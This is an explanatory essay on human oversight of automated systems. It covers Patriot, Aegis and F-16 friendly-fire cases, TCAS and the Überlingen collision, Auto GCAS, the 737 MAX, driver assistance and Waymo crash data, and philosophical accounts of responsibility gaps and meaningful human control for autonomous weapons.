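They traced the problem to decisions made years before the war. Over 25 years, designers had automated functions one by one and left the crew to deal with whatever the software could not handle. Nobody had properly worked out what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train crews for them. Operators gradually went from controlling the system to supervising it, but the army kept training and assigning them much as before.

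Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully fix this and that training and operating procedures did not include the warnings. Crews practised fixed drills, and units often gave key positions to inexperienced soldiers. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had strengthened a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system. The army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

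Other evidence supports parts of this account. According to a briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow friendly and enemy aircraft had deteriorated. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?*, Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a battery, recalls false missile tracks, some where there was nothing and others that were American aircraft. His account comes from one battery, but it fits the test results that Hawley describes.

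Hawley recommended giving soldiers much more expertise and real control over firing decisions. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it, but acknowledged that a largely automatic protocol would be needed against heavy missile attacks. In 2003 there were few missiles and thousands of friendly flights, so a slower procedure would have carried less risk and prevented more harm, but the same procedure might be fatal if dozens of missiles arrived together.

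Better supervisors alone might not have prevented the shootdowns. Hawley's team reconstructed the causes and did not compare crews with different training, so nobody can say how many shootdowns better training would have prevented. An expert in the position of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would still have received no transponder signal, seen a false symbol and had about a minute to decide. The expert's main advantage would have been knowing that Patriot made this kind of mistake.

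### USS Gettysburg and the aircraft lost in 2026

On 22 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody suffered major injuries. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ship's carrier group with drones and missiles, and the crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

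Navy investigators blamed a rapid series of mistakes after a long pattern of rushed training and equipment failures, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Breaking Defense reports that they also found people at several levels had failed to notice warning signs or speak up, and had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy also told Janes that the ship had trained too little with the rest of its carrier group.

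The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. Task & Purpose reports that they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Fogarty, by contrast, had found that the Vincennes' captain acted prudently on the information he had.

The ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, according to one account of the investigation cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The Navy did not attribute the shootdown to any single hardware fault, but when identification systems fail this often, a missing reply is weaker evidence that the target is an enemy, as it is with the friend-or-foe device on a rifle.

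A larger loss in 2026 may have had little to do with automated air defence. Early on 2 March, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) quotes US Central Command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake. But The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources, the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the F-15Es. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port.

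*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that by September the Congressional Research Service was listing the three jets as losses to friendly fire. The listing does not explain what caused the friendly fire. If the newspaper's sources are right, a pilot made the final decision, but it is unclear how much any automated classification influenced him.

Another case followed on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation continues, and it's unclear whether anything hit the jet. Taking the decision to fire away from automated ground defences would not end friendly fire.

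### Good data ignored and bad data accepted

The best-documented cases went wrong in different ways.

| Case | What the equipment indicated | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Correct altitude and civilian code on the main system, a misleading military code on one readout | Believed the military code and false spoken reports |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile, and no IFF reply | Accepted the classification and fired |
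| F/A-18, 2003 | An incoming missile, at two batteries | Fired, in breach of launch procedures |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unreliable identification equipment | Relied on it too much and fired |

A rule to trust the machine might have saved the airliner, but would have made the Tornado's destruction more certain. Telling crews to trust their own judgment instead would not have helped on the Vincennes, where most of the crew believed they were facing an F-14. Both crews needed a check that was independent of the source of the error. On the Vincennes, the altitude shown on another console would have provided one, and the Patriot crew might have learned from headquarters that friendly aircraft were returning.

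Extra time would have helped in only one of these two cases. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, their display would probably have stopped showing it as a missile. The captain of the Vincennes did wait while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 10, but the information he received got worse.

The cases don't show that full automation would have done better. A person ordered the launch against the Tornado, but the track had already met all of Patriot's criteria, so the automatic mode would probably have fired too. The Vincennes case is less clear because the result would have depended on criteria that people had written in advance, probably without a delayed airliner and a gun battle in mind. The ship's computer held data consistent with an airliner, but a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within 10 miles and ignored warnings would still have destroyed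 the airliner.

These accidents also do not show how often crews prevent errors. Shootdowns lead to inquiries, but a correct decision to hold fire may leave no public record. If Riggs's battery often saw false missile tracks, either its crew or the software must have rejected many of them. The public record for Patriot in 2003 includes two machine errors that people failed to catch, but not the number they caught. Without that number, c in the override formula could be close to zero or close to one.

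## Delegation in aircraft and cars

Error rates are easier to measure in civil aviation and road traffic than in air defence. Authorities know roughly how many hours aircraft fly and how many miles cars drive, and serious crashes seldom go unnoticed, so researchers can compare accident rates with and without automation.

### Collision advice in airliners

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate whether any is on a collision course. It first announces "traffic". If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio to advise opposite directions. US rules have required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats since December 1993, according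 to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*.

TCAS divides the work in almost the opposite way to Mex's drone, where the pilot chose the target and the software steered. TCAS gathers the data, assesses the danger and selects the action, and the pilot has about five seconds to start carrying it out. According to official guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a slow or reluctant response can cancel the protection.

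MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) measured how well TCAS prevents near collisions in 500,000 simulated encounters. If both crews follow the advice, the risk of a near collision with the new version is 1.59% of what it would be without TCAS, compared with 1.61% for the previous version. The new version was mainly meant to help when a crew ignored or misunderstood the advice.

Some crews misunderstood an advisory in the old version of TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system used in aircraft. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" left pilots to work out which way to adjust. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from the European air traffic organisation, lists among the old version's safety problems that pilots unintentionally responded in the opposite direction. The new version replaced that wording with "Level off, level off", according to a guide to the system by the FAA,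 the US aviation regulator.

By design, TCAS also gives no resolution advisories close to the ground, where they could be dangerous or too frequent. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided about 300 feet above the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. TCAS had given the airliner's crew a "traffic" alert some 20 seconds earlier, but at that height it could not issue a resolution advisory.

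ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system TCAS, sets the threshold for an alert differently. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For ACAS X, they gave a computer a model of how aircraft are likely to move and assigned penalties to collisions, alerts and changes of advice. The computer then calculated the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each of millions of situations and stored the results in a table, which the system consults in flight. The pilot's job stays the same, but the penalties make the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections explicit, and engineers can adjust it.

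### Überlingen: two correct instructions and a collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 airliner were flying toward each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The German accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). A controller for the Swiss air traffic service, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, advised the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

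The 757's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction to descend, unaware of the advisories because TCAS did not transmit them to air traffic control. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when the aircraft met, so the 757 would have passed about that far above it if it had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed, as TCAS advised, the gap would have been wider still.

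At the time of the Überlingen collision, pilots lacked a clear rule for choosing between a controller's instruction and a conflicting advisory from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised international regulations as ambiguous about how to respond to an advisory. Seventeen months before the collision, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. International rules now put the advisory first, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots.

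This rule works because crews no longer have to judge within seconds which source is right. It also relies on TCAS, which has fresher data than the controller's radar and has already coordinated a direction with the other aircraft. Engineers also improved the new version's ability to reverse its advice to one crew if the other moves the wrong way.

### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls from the pilot to prevent a crash into the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and continually calculates whether an automatic recovery would still clear the ground. When there is almost no margin left, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Defence Blog reports that the pilot doesn't need to do anything but can override the system.

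The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. If both figures hold, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of F-16 deaths. One trainee it saved had passed out from the force of a turn, according to Edwards AFB, the base that tested the system, so a warning would not have helped him.

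Pilots would switch off an automatic recovery system that often took control unnecessarily, so its timing matters. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and most dives that look dangerous end when the pilot pulls up. Suppose that pilots make 100,000 steep dives, and that in five of them the pilot is unconscious or has lost track of the ground. Eight seconds before the last safe moment to pull up, 20,000 alert pilots may not yet have begun to do so. Half a second before it, perhaps only five alert pilots have not. A system that acted at the later point would therefore interrupt five alert pilots instead of 20,000, and it would still save the other five pilots, provided the automatic recovery works.

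In this example, waiting raises the share of diving pilots who need help (the base rate) from about one in 4,000 to one in two. But it leaves little margin for an error in the map or the predicted path.

According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 flights in development tests that ended in 2010. The tests are good evidence that it pulls up when it should, but they don't measure the rate of unwanted activations in ordinary service, which would require a count per flying hour. DefenceTalk reports that engineers later adjusted the path predictions and altitude buffers, partly to make such activations less likely.

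### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a repeated command

The Boeing 737 MAX also had software that could act without the pilot's approval. In manual flight, if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, the software, known as MCAS, moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018, a false reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. The same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

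Boeing relied on the crew as the safeguard, assuming in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it within about four seconds. But the manuals did not describe MCAS before the first crash, and the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings that divided the pilots' attention. Three crews are known to have faced the fault in service, and one landed safely. That crew, flying the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor too, but could not turn the tail back by hand at high speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

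Auto GCAS and MCAS both acted without anyone approving the action, but their false alarms have very different results. An unwanted pull-up near the ground usually only annoys the pilot and leaves the F-16 higher, while an unwanted dive soon after take-off can kill everyone aboard. MCAS also repeated its action, so pilots who had corrected it once had to do so again.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare the two sensors and do nothing if they disagree. It now acts only once for each real event, and always weakly enough for pilots to counter it by pulling back on the control column.

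### Cars that need a watchful driver

Automatic emergency braking in cars resembles Auto GCAS, since a person drives and the machine intervenes only when a crash is imminent. *Advanced driver assistance*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cites a finding that a collision warning alone reduces rear-end crashes by 27%, while a warning with automatic braking halves them. The extra benefit comes from letting the machine brake as well as detect the danger.

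In a car with partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed continuously while the driver watches for mistakes. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) found no convincing evidence that this prevents more crashes than automatic braking and lane-departure prevention do. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than those with lane-departure prevention alone. Nissan Rogues with partial automation did crash less on motorways, but they also crashed less on slow roads where drivers would rarely have used it, so the difference may come from the people who bought the option. The data also showed only which cars had the system, not whether it was on.

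Two fatal crashes in 2024 show how drivers' supervision of automation can fail. In each, a Ford travelling at more than 70 miles an hour in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked. Just before each crash, the driver ahead had swerved around the stationary car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that both Ford drivers had relied too much on the automation. One was looking at the dashboard screen, and the other had been drinking and was probably using a phone.

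Ford used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road and alerted them if they looked away for too long, but even a brief glance forward reset the timer. If the alert sounded after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and glanced up for half a second could spend 89% of the journey not watching the road without triggering the alert. The camera also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

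The best-known failure of this kind occurred in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg (recalled in Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, 2026). She was pushing a bicycle across a street at night, away from any crossing. Federal investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

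When the software finally recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds remained. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own software drove. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to cover these gaps, but was watching a video on a phone. (Who should answer for such a failure is a separate question.)

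Uber and the Air Force both reduced false alarms by delaying the machine's response. The F-16's software delays only as long as it can still recover the aircraft. Uber's delay used up nearly all the time the car had to brake, and its plan depended on an operator who had little to do for most of the drive.

### Cars with no driver

Waymo's taxis have no one at the wheel, although remote staff can advise them. The newest peer-reviewed crash rates come from the company's own researchers. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared 127 million driverless miles with human driving in the same counties, weighting the human data to match where and when the taxis drove. The weighting matters because the taxis do about four times as large a share of their driving late at night as people do, and human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. (Awan, 2026, *Waymo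 research*).

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an outside check in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study. They read 736 accounts of crashes involving automated vehicles and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The table also includes newer figures from Waymo's website.

| Source | Driverless miles | Human comparison group | Difference in crash rate |
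|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Same counties, matched by place and time | 82% lower for any injury, 90% lower for serious or fatal injury |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Same urban areas, without motorways | 68% lower for all reportable crashes, 81% lower for injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Same cities, adjusted for place | 82% lower for any injury, 95% lower for serious or fatal injury |

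The three results are not independent, because all use crash reports that Waymo must file with the government and mileage that it chooses to publish. Waymo's website adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%, which is still large.

Injuries fell partly because there were fewer people in the cars to hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo taxis that crashed were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that, across all operators, driverless cars' crashes injured somebody less often than human drivers' crashes did, and that occupancy accounted for about 42% of that gap. Occupancy cannot explain the 68% reduction in all reportable crashes, because that figure includes crashes where nobody was hurt.

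The pattern of crashes also suggests that the software drives more safely. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's taxis rear-ended other cars 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended the taxis 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Jang found that driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

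The human comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so these rates do not show that the software is better than a careful, sober driver. They also leave out the blocked ambulances and illegally passed school buses that Streetsblog mentions. They provide little evidence about deaths, because drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in only one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo could have expected only about one in the period studied.

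The figures also do not cover other companies. Cruise, a former competitor, did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a comparable rate. In 2023, one of its cars hit a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The software had misjudged the type of collision, which was an error in the assessment step.

### Conditions that war removes

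Delegation worked best when the machine had to detect a simple physical danger, such as another aircraft or the ground ahead. TCAS can work without distinguishing an airliner from a bomber because the right response is the same for both, whereas an air-defence crew's response depends almost entirely on that distinction. Herzberg's death shows that identification can cause trouble even on a road, when the software's prediction depends on how it has classified an object.

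A false alarm also usually did little harm. An unnecessary climb disturbs an aircraft's passengers, but a missile fired at them by mistake may kill them. MCAS is the exception among these systems because its automatic action caused the disaster.

Software used in war has to work against an enemy who jams signals, builds decoys and changes camouflage. Airliners do not face this problem when avoiding collisions, because mountains are not disguised and pilots keep their transponders on so that others can avoid them. If software fails in one situation in 100, a taxi may meet that situation once in 100 journeys, but an enemy who discovers it can create it every time. An error rate measured last month may therefore be a poor guide to the next attack.

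Feedback is also weaker in war than in civil transport. Regulators receive reports of even minor crashes involving driverless cars, and engineers can replay the data. If a missile hits a misidentified building, the attacker may never learn of the mistake. Peacetime feedback can be slow too. Regulators grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet only after the second crash, more than four months after the first, but airlines could then wait for a redesign. An army that switches off a faulty air defence system during a missile attack may lose the people it protects.

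Some military tasks take place under mostly the same conditions as in peacetime. Terrain is as predictable in combat as in training, so the case for Auto GCAS largely still holds, although low flying may cause more unwanted activations. Steering a drone towards an object that a pilot has already selected is also a narrow task, and a camera can often record the result. Selecting the object is much less like what TCAS or a driverless taxi does.

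## Who is responsible when the error is shared

Someone may be called responsible for a mistaken strike or a fatal crash because they caused a death, had the job of preventing it, owe an explanation or compensation, deserve blame, or are guilty of a crime. When people and machines share the work, these descriptions may apply to different people.

An invented case makes it easier to compare the main views. An army has a weapon that watches a road and attacks military lorries. In tests it classified 2% of civilian lorries as military, and the maker told the army about this error rate. A commander chooses which road the weapon watches, and an operator has ten seconds to veto each attack. One day the weapon mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, the operator does not veto the attack, and the driver dies.

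The 2% is a share of the civilian lorries that pass, so the number of errors depends on how many pass. If nobody vetoes an attack, the army should expect one wrong attack if 50 civilian lorries pass and ten if 500 do.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. Under this principle, responsibility for what a machine does usually depends on whether it works as its manual describes. If it does, the operator is responsible for the results, because the manual gave the operator control. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

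Matthias's next premise is that machines that keep learning in use fit neither half of this rule. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Neither the manufacturer nor the owner could have predicted what the lift would learn in that building. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, so errors are part of how they work, not defects. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly held responsible for what it does. He calls this the responsibility gap and thinks we will have to deal with it, because we will not give up the machines.

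The army in the lorry case knows more than the maker of the lift. If the weapon stopped learning before the tests, the army could predict that there would be deaths like this one, though nobody could have predicted this particular death. Matthias would not accept this answer. He writes in a footnote that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible. But we often blame people for risks they know only as probabilities. Someone who drops a brick from a bridge onto a motorway does not know whether it will hit a car, but they are to blame if it does.

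The argument is stronger if the weapon keeps learning at the roadside, because the 2% error rate then no longer applies. But the commander has then chosen to use a lethal weapon with an unknown error rate, and can be asked to justify that choice.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turns the gap into an argument against autonomous weapons. His first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least respect we owe an enemy, and thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He then imagines an aircraft, directed by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and goes through the people who might answer for it:

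- The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to make choices they could not predict.
- The commander cannot fairly answer for a choice that the machine really made.
- The machine cannot answer either, because punishment requires an ability to suffer, which Sparrow does not expect machines to have in the foreseeable future.

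If nobody can answer for such deaths, using the weapon is unethical.

Sparrow's own reasoning leaves no responsibility gap in the lorry case, because the maker disclosed the weapon's limitation and responsibility therefore passes to those who chose to use it. He also accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon resembles long-range artillery, where the commander is responsible for shells that land off target. He sees a gap only when a machine has something like aims of its own. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who can make decisions but cannot bear full responsibility for them.

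Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that when child soldiers kill, there is little doubt that the adults who armed them and sent them out are responsible. This is a good reply to Sparrow's comparison, but it works because arming a child is itself wrong. Sending out a well-tested weapon may not be wrong, so we still need a standard for deciding when it is.

Sparrow points out that requiring a person to approve each attack does not avoid the problem. A pilot who sees only icons produced by software depends on the software to identify targets correctly. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was in much the same position.

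### Commanders and tolerated failures

Military writers usually hold commanders responsible for whatever they deploy. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any accountability gap results from what institutions choose or neglect to do, not from the technology. A US Navy captain can lose command over a negligent collision that happens while the captain is asleep, because captains must build crews that act responsibly without them. In Filler's view, a commander who lets a machine carry out an attack likewise remains responsible for it. The faster the machine acts, the more depends on decisions made beforehand, such as where it may operate and what it may attack.

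On this view the commander must answer for the lorry driver's death. Whether the commander also deserves blame depends on those earlier decisions, such as whether to send the weapon to a road that civilians had almost stopped using or to the main road out of a town. Filler adds that refusing to use a machine can also be wrong, if the machine would have spared civilians whom a less discriminating human process would kill.

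The example of the captain has limits, because losing a command is a professional penalty that officers accept as a risk when they take the job. Sending someone to prison for an error they could not have prevented would be much harder to justify, and this is the unfairness that worries Sparrow.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what the machines do. If a general had done this for the roadside weapon, the driver's family would know whom to ask for an explanation. The general would also have had a strong reason to ask about the 2% and the traffic before accepting. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty, so the proposal works better for explanations and resignations than for criminal punishment.

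Simpson and Müller compare a weapon to a bridge. A public authority decides how reliable the bridge must be, which they call its tolerance level. Engineers must build it to that standard, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a sound bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough would have taken resources better used elsewhere.

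A weapon's tolerance level would set how reliably it must attack only combatants. Simpson and Müller give the example of a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If the tolerance level permits that rate, nobody is to blame for those deaths, although they are tragic and override the victims' rights. Somebody may still owe compensation, just as the seller of a useful drug may owe it for a rare side effect.

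They would allow any such deaths only if non-combatants face less risk than an all-human force would pose, and only if that risk is as low as is technologically feasible. The table applies their approach to the lorry case.

| What an inquiry finds | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The maker measured an error rate of 5% and reported 2% | The maker |
| The authorities licensed the weapon without proper tests | The authorities |
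| The licence covered only roads without civilian traffic | The commander who sent it elsewhere |
| Human crews would have put civilians at less risk, or a feasible change would have halved the error rate | Those who approved the weapon |
| None of these | Nobody, though the state may owe compensation |

An inquiry cannot tell from one death which row applies, because the weapon makes such errors even when it works as licensed. It would need the record of many weapons of this type. If those weapons had examined 1,000 civilian lorries and attacked 20, that would fit the 2% rate, but 60 attacks would not.

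The first condition is hard to check because, as Bo noted, there are no statistics on human targeting errors. Whether the weapon meets it also depends on how much the army uses the weapon. A weapon with a lower error rate than human crews could still fail if it examined many more lorries than they would have.

The comparison with a bridge is also weaker for civilians in an enemy country, who have no say in the standard for a weapon used near them, whereas most people who cross a bridge benefit from it and have some say, through their government, in how safe it must be. Simpson and Müller reply that these civilians would still have reason to prefer a weapon that put them at less risk than human soldiers would. They compare the weapon to a dam, which could collapse on the villages below but still leaves them safer than they were with regular floods. Their reply assumes that the war would have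 happened anyway. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons might make governments too willing to go to war, and do not claim to have settled whether using them is right overall.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the cases Elish describes, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. Bo cites her finding that people kept holding pilots responsible as automation took over more of the control of aircraft, and sees a similar tendency to hold users responsible in some cases involving self-driving cars.

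After an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The car's operator, who had been watching a video, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator was partly to blame, but Uber's design choices had made the operator the only safeguard.

The lorry case shows that the person with the most control over errors may not be the one who is blamed for them. Suppose that 500 civilian lorries pass in a month, so the weapon wrongly selects ten of them, and that the operator's screen is clear enough to reveal only five of these errors. A perfectly attentive operator could save five drivers, while the commander could have saved nine by choosing a road with a tenth of the traffic. But the record of every attack will show that the operator had the chance to veto it, and probably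 won't include how the commander chose the road.

Filler describes how senior officers can benefit from this by claiming they lacked knowledge or control, so that accountability falls on their juniors.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for a machine to be under meaningful human control. The "tracking" condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The "tracing" condition requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the machine can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

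Neither condition requires somebody to approve each action. The Air Force's automatic ground-collision system takes the controls without the pilot's approval, but it responds to a reason almost every pilot has, to avoid hitting the ground. Its engineers understand when and how it will act. A person who approves every attack after a glance at a screen may have less control over those attacks than people have over the collision system.

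The roadside weapon partly meets the tracking condition. The army's reason for sparing civilians affects what the weapon does in 98% of cases. But if the weapon classifies only the shapes of lorries, it will not respond to a military driver who gets out and raises his hands, although the commander would have an overwhelming reason to spare him. Whether the weapon meets the tracing condition depends on what the people using it understand. A commander who read the test report and knew the traffic would satisfy the condition. An operator with an hour's training might not, because they know who will be blamed but do not understand the machine well enough to deserve the blame.

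The two conditions help identify what is missing, but they do not settle how much control is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no figure for how reliably a weapon must respond to the reason for sparing civilians, so somebody still has to decide whether 98% reliability is acceptable.

### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a number for one part of the problem, a person's causal contribution. They ask how much of what finally happens is still uncertain to someone who already knows everything the machine has done. With a simple alarm, the formula is:

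Human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's output (alarm or no alarm) and Z is the outcome (attack or no attack). H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an outcome that has probability p of happening:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit if the outcome has a 50% chance of happening, and zero if it is certain. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know whether the alarm sounded.

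Suppose a machine examines 100 objects and raises an alarm for 50 of them. One operator attacks exactly those 50. A randomly chosen object has a 50% chance of being attacked, so H(Z) is 1 bit. But once we know whether the alarm sounded, we know what the operator will do, so H(Z | Y) is zero. The operator's share is 0/1, or zero.

A second operator disagrees with the machine in 10 of the 50 cases with an alarm and 10 of the 50 without one. This operator also attacks 50 objects in total, so H(Z) is still 1 bit. The chance of an attack is 80% after an alarm and 20% without one, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty in either case. The second operator's share is therefore 72%. The table extends the example, with disagreements split evenly between cases with and without an alarm.

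| How often the person agrees with the machine | Person's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% |

Douer and Meyer then calculated the share for people who made the best possible use of a machine's advice. If person and machine weigh errors in the same way, the person's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as good. If both are equally good, the person's share is about 40% to 60% when both are highly accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor. In this model it makes no difference whether a person must approve each attack or can only stop it, because the person has the final say in both cases. The model leaves out time pressure, which can make these two arrangements very different in practice.

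The person has more to contribute when the machine's threshold does not suit the task. In an example from Douer and Meyer, an alarm catches almost every defective item but also flags 65% of the intact ones, and only 51% of the items it flags are defective. Their model predicts a human share of 73% when a poor judge uses this alarm, compared with 12% for an equally sensitive alarm whose threshold suits the person's priorities. The share is higher because the person has more false alarms to sort out, so a large human share is not always good.

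Their experiment with rectangles, in which students used an aid to find defective factory items, also compared the share the model predicted, the share students actually had, and students' ratings of their own contribution. The ratings run from 1 to 7. The last column shows how far students agreed that another person using the same aid "remains responsible".

| Student | Aid | Predicted share | Actual share | Own contribution | Another person's responsibility |
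|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Weak students with the strong aid relied too much on their own judgment, so their share of responsibility was nearly four times what it should have been. The students' ratings followed the same pattern as their actual shares, so they had a fairly good sense of how much they had contributed. But their opinion of the aid influenced these ratings more than their actual share did. If this holds outside the laboratory, operators may feel less responsible simply because they have heard that a machine is very good.

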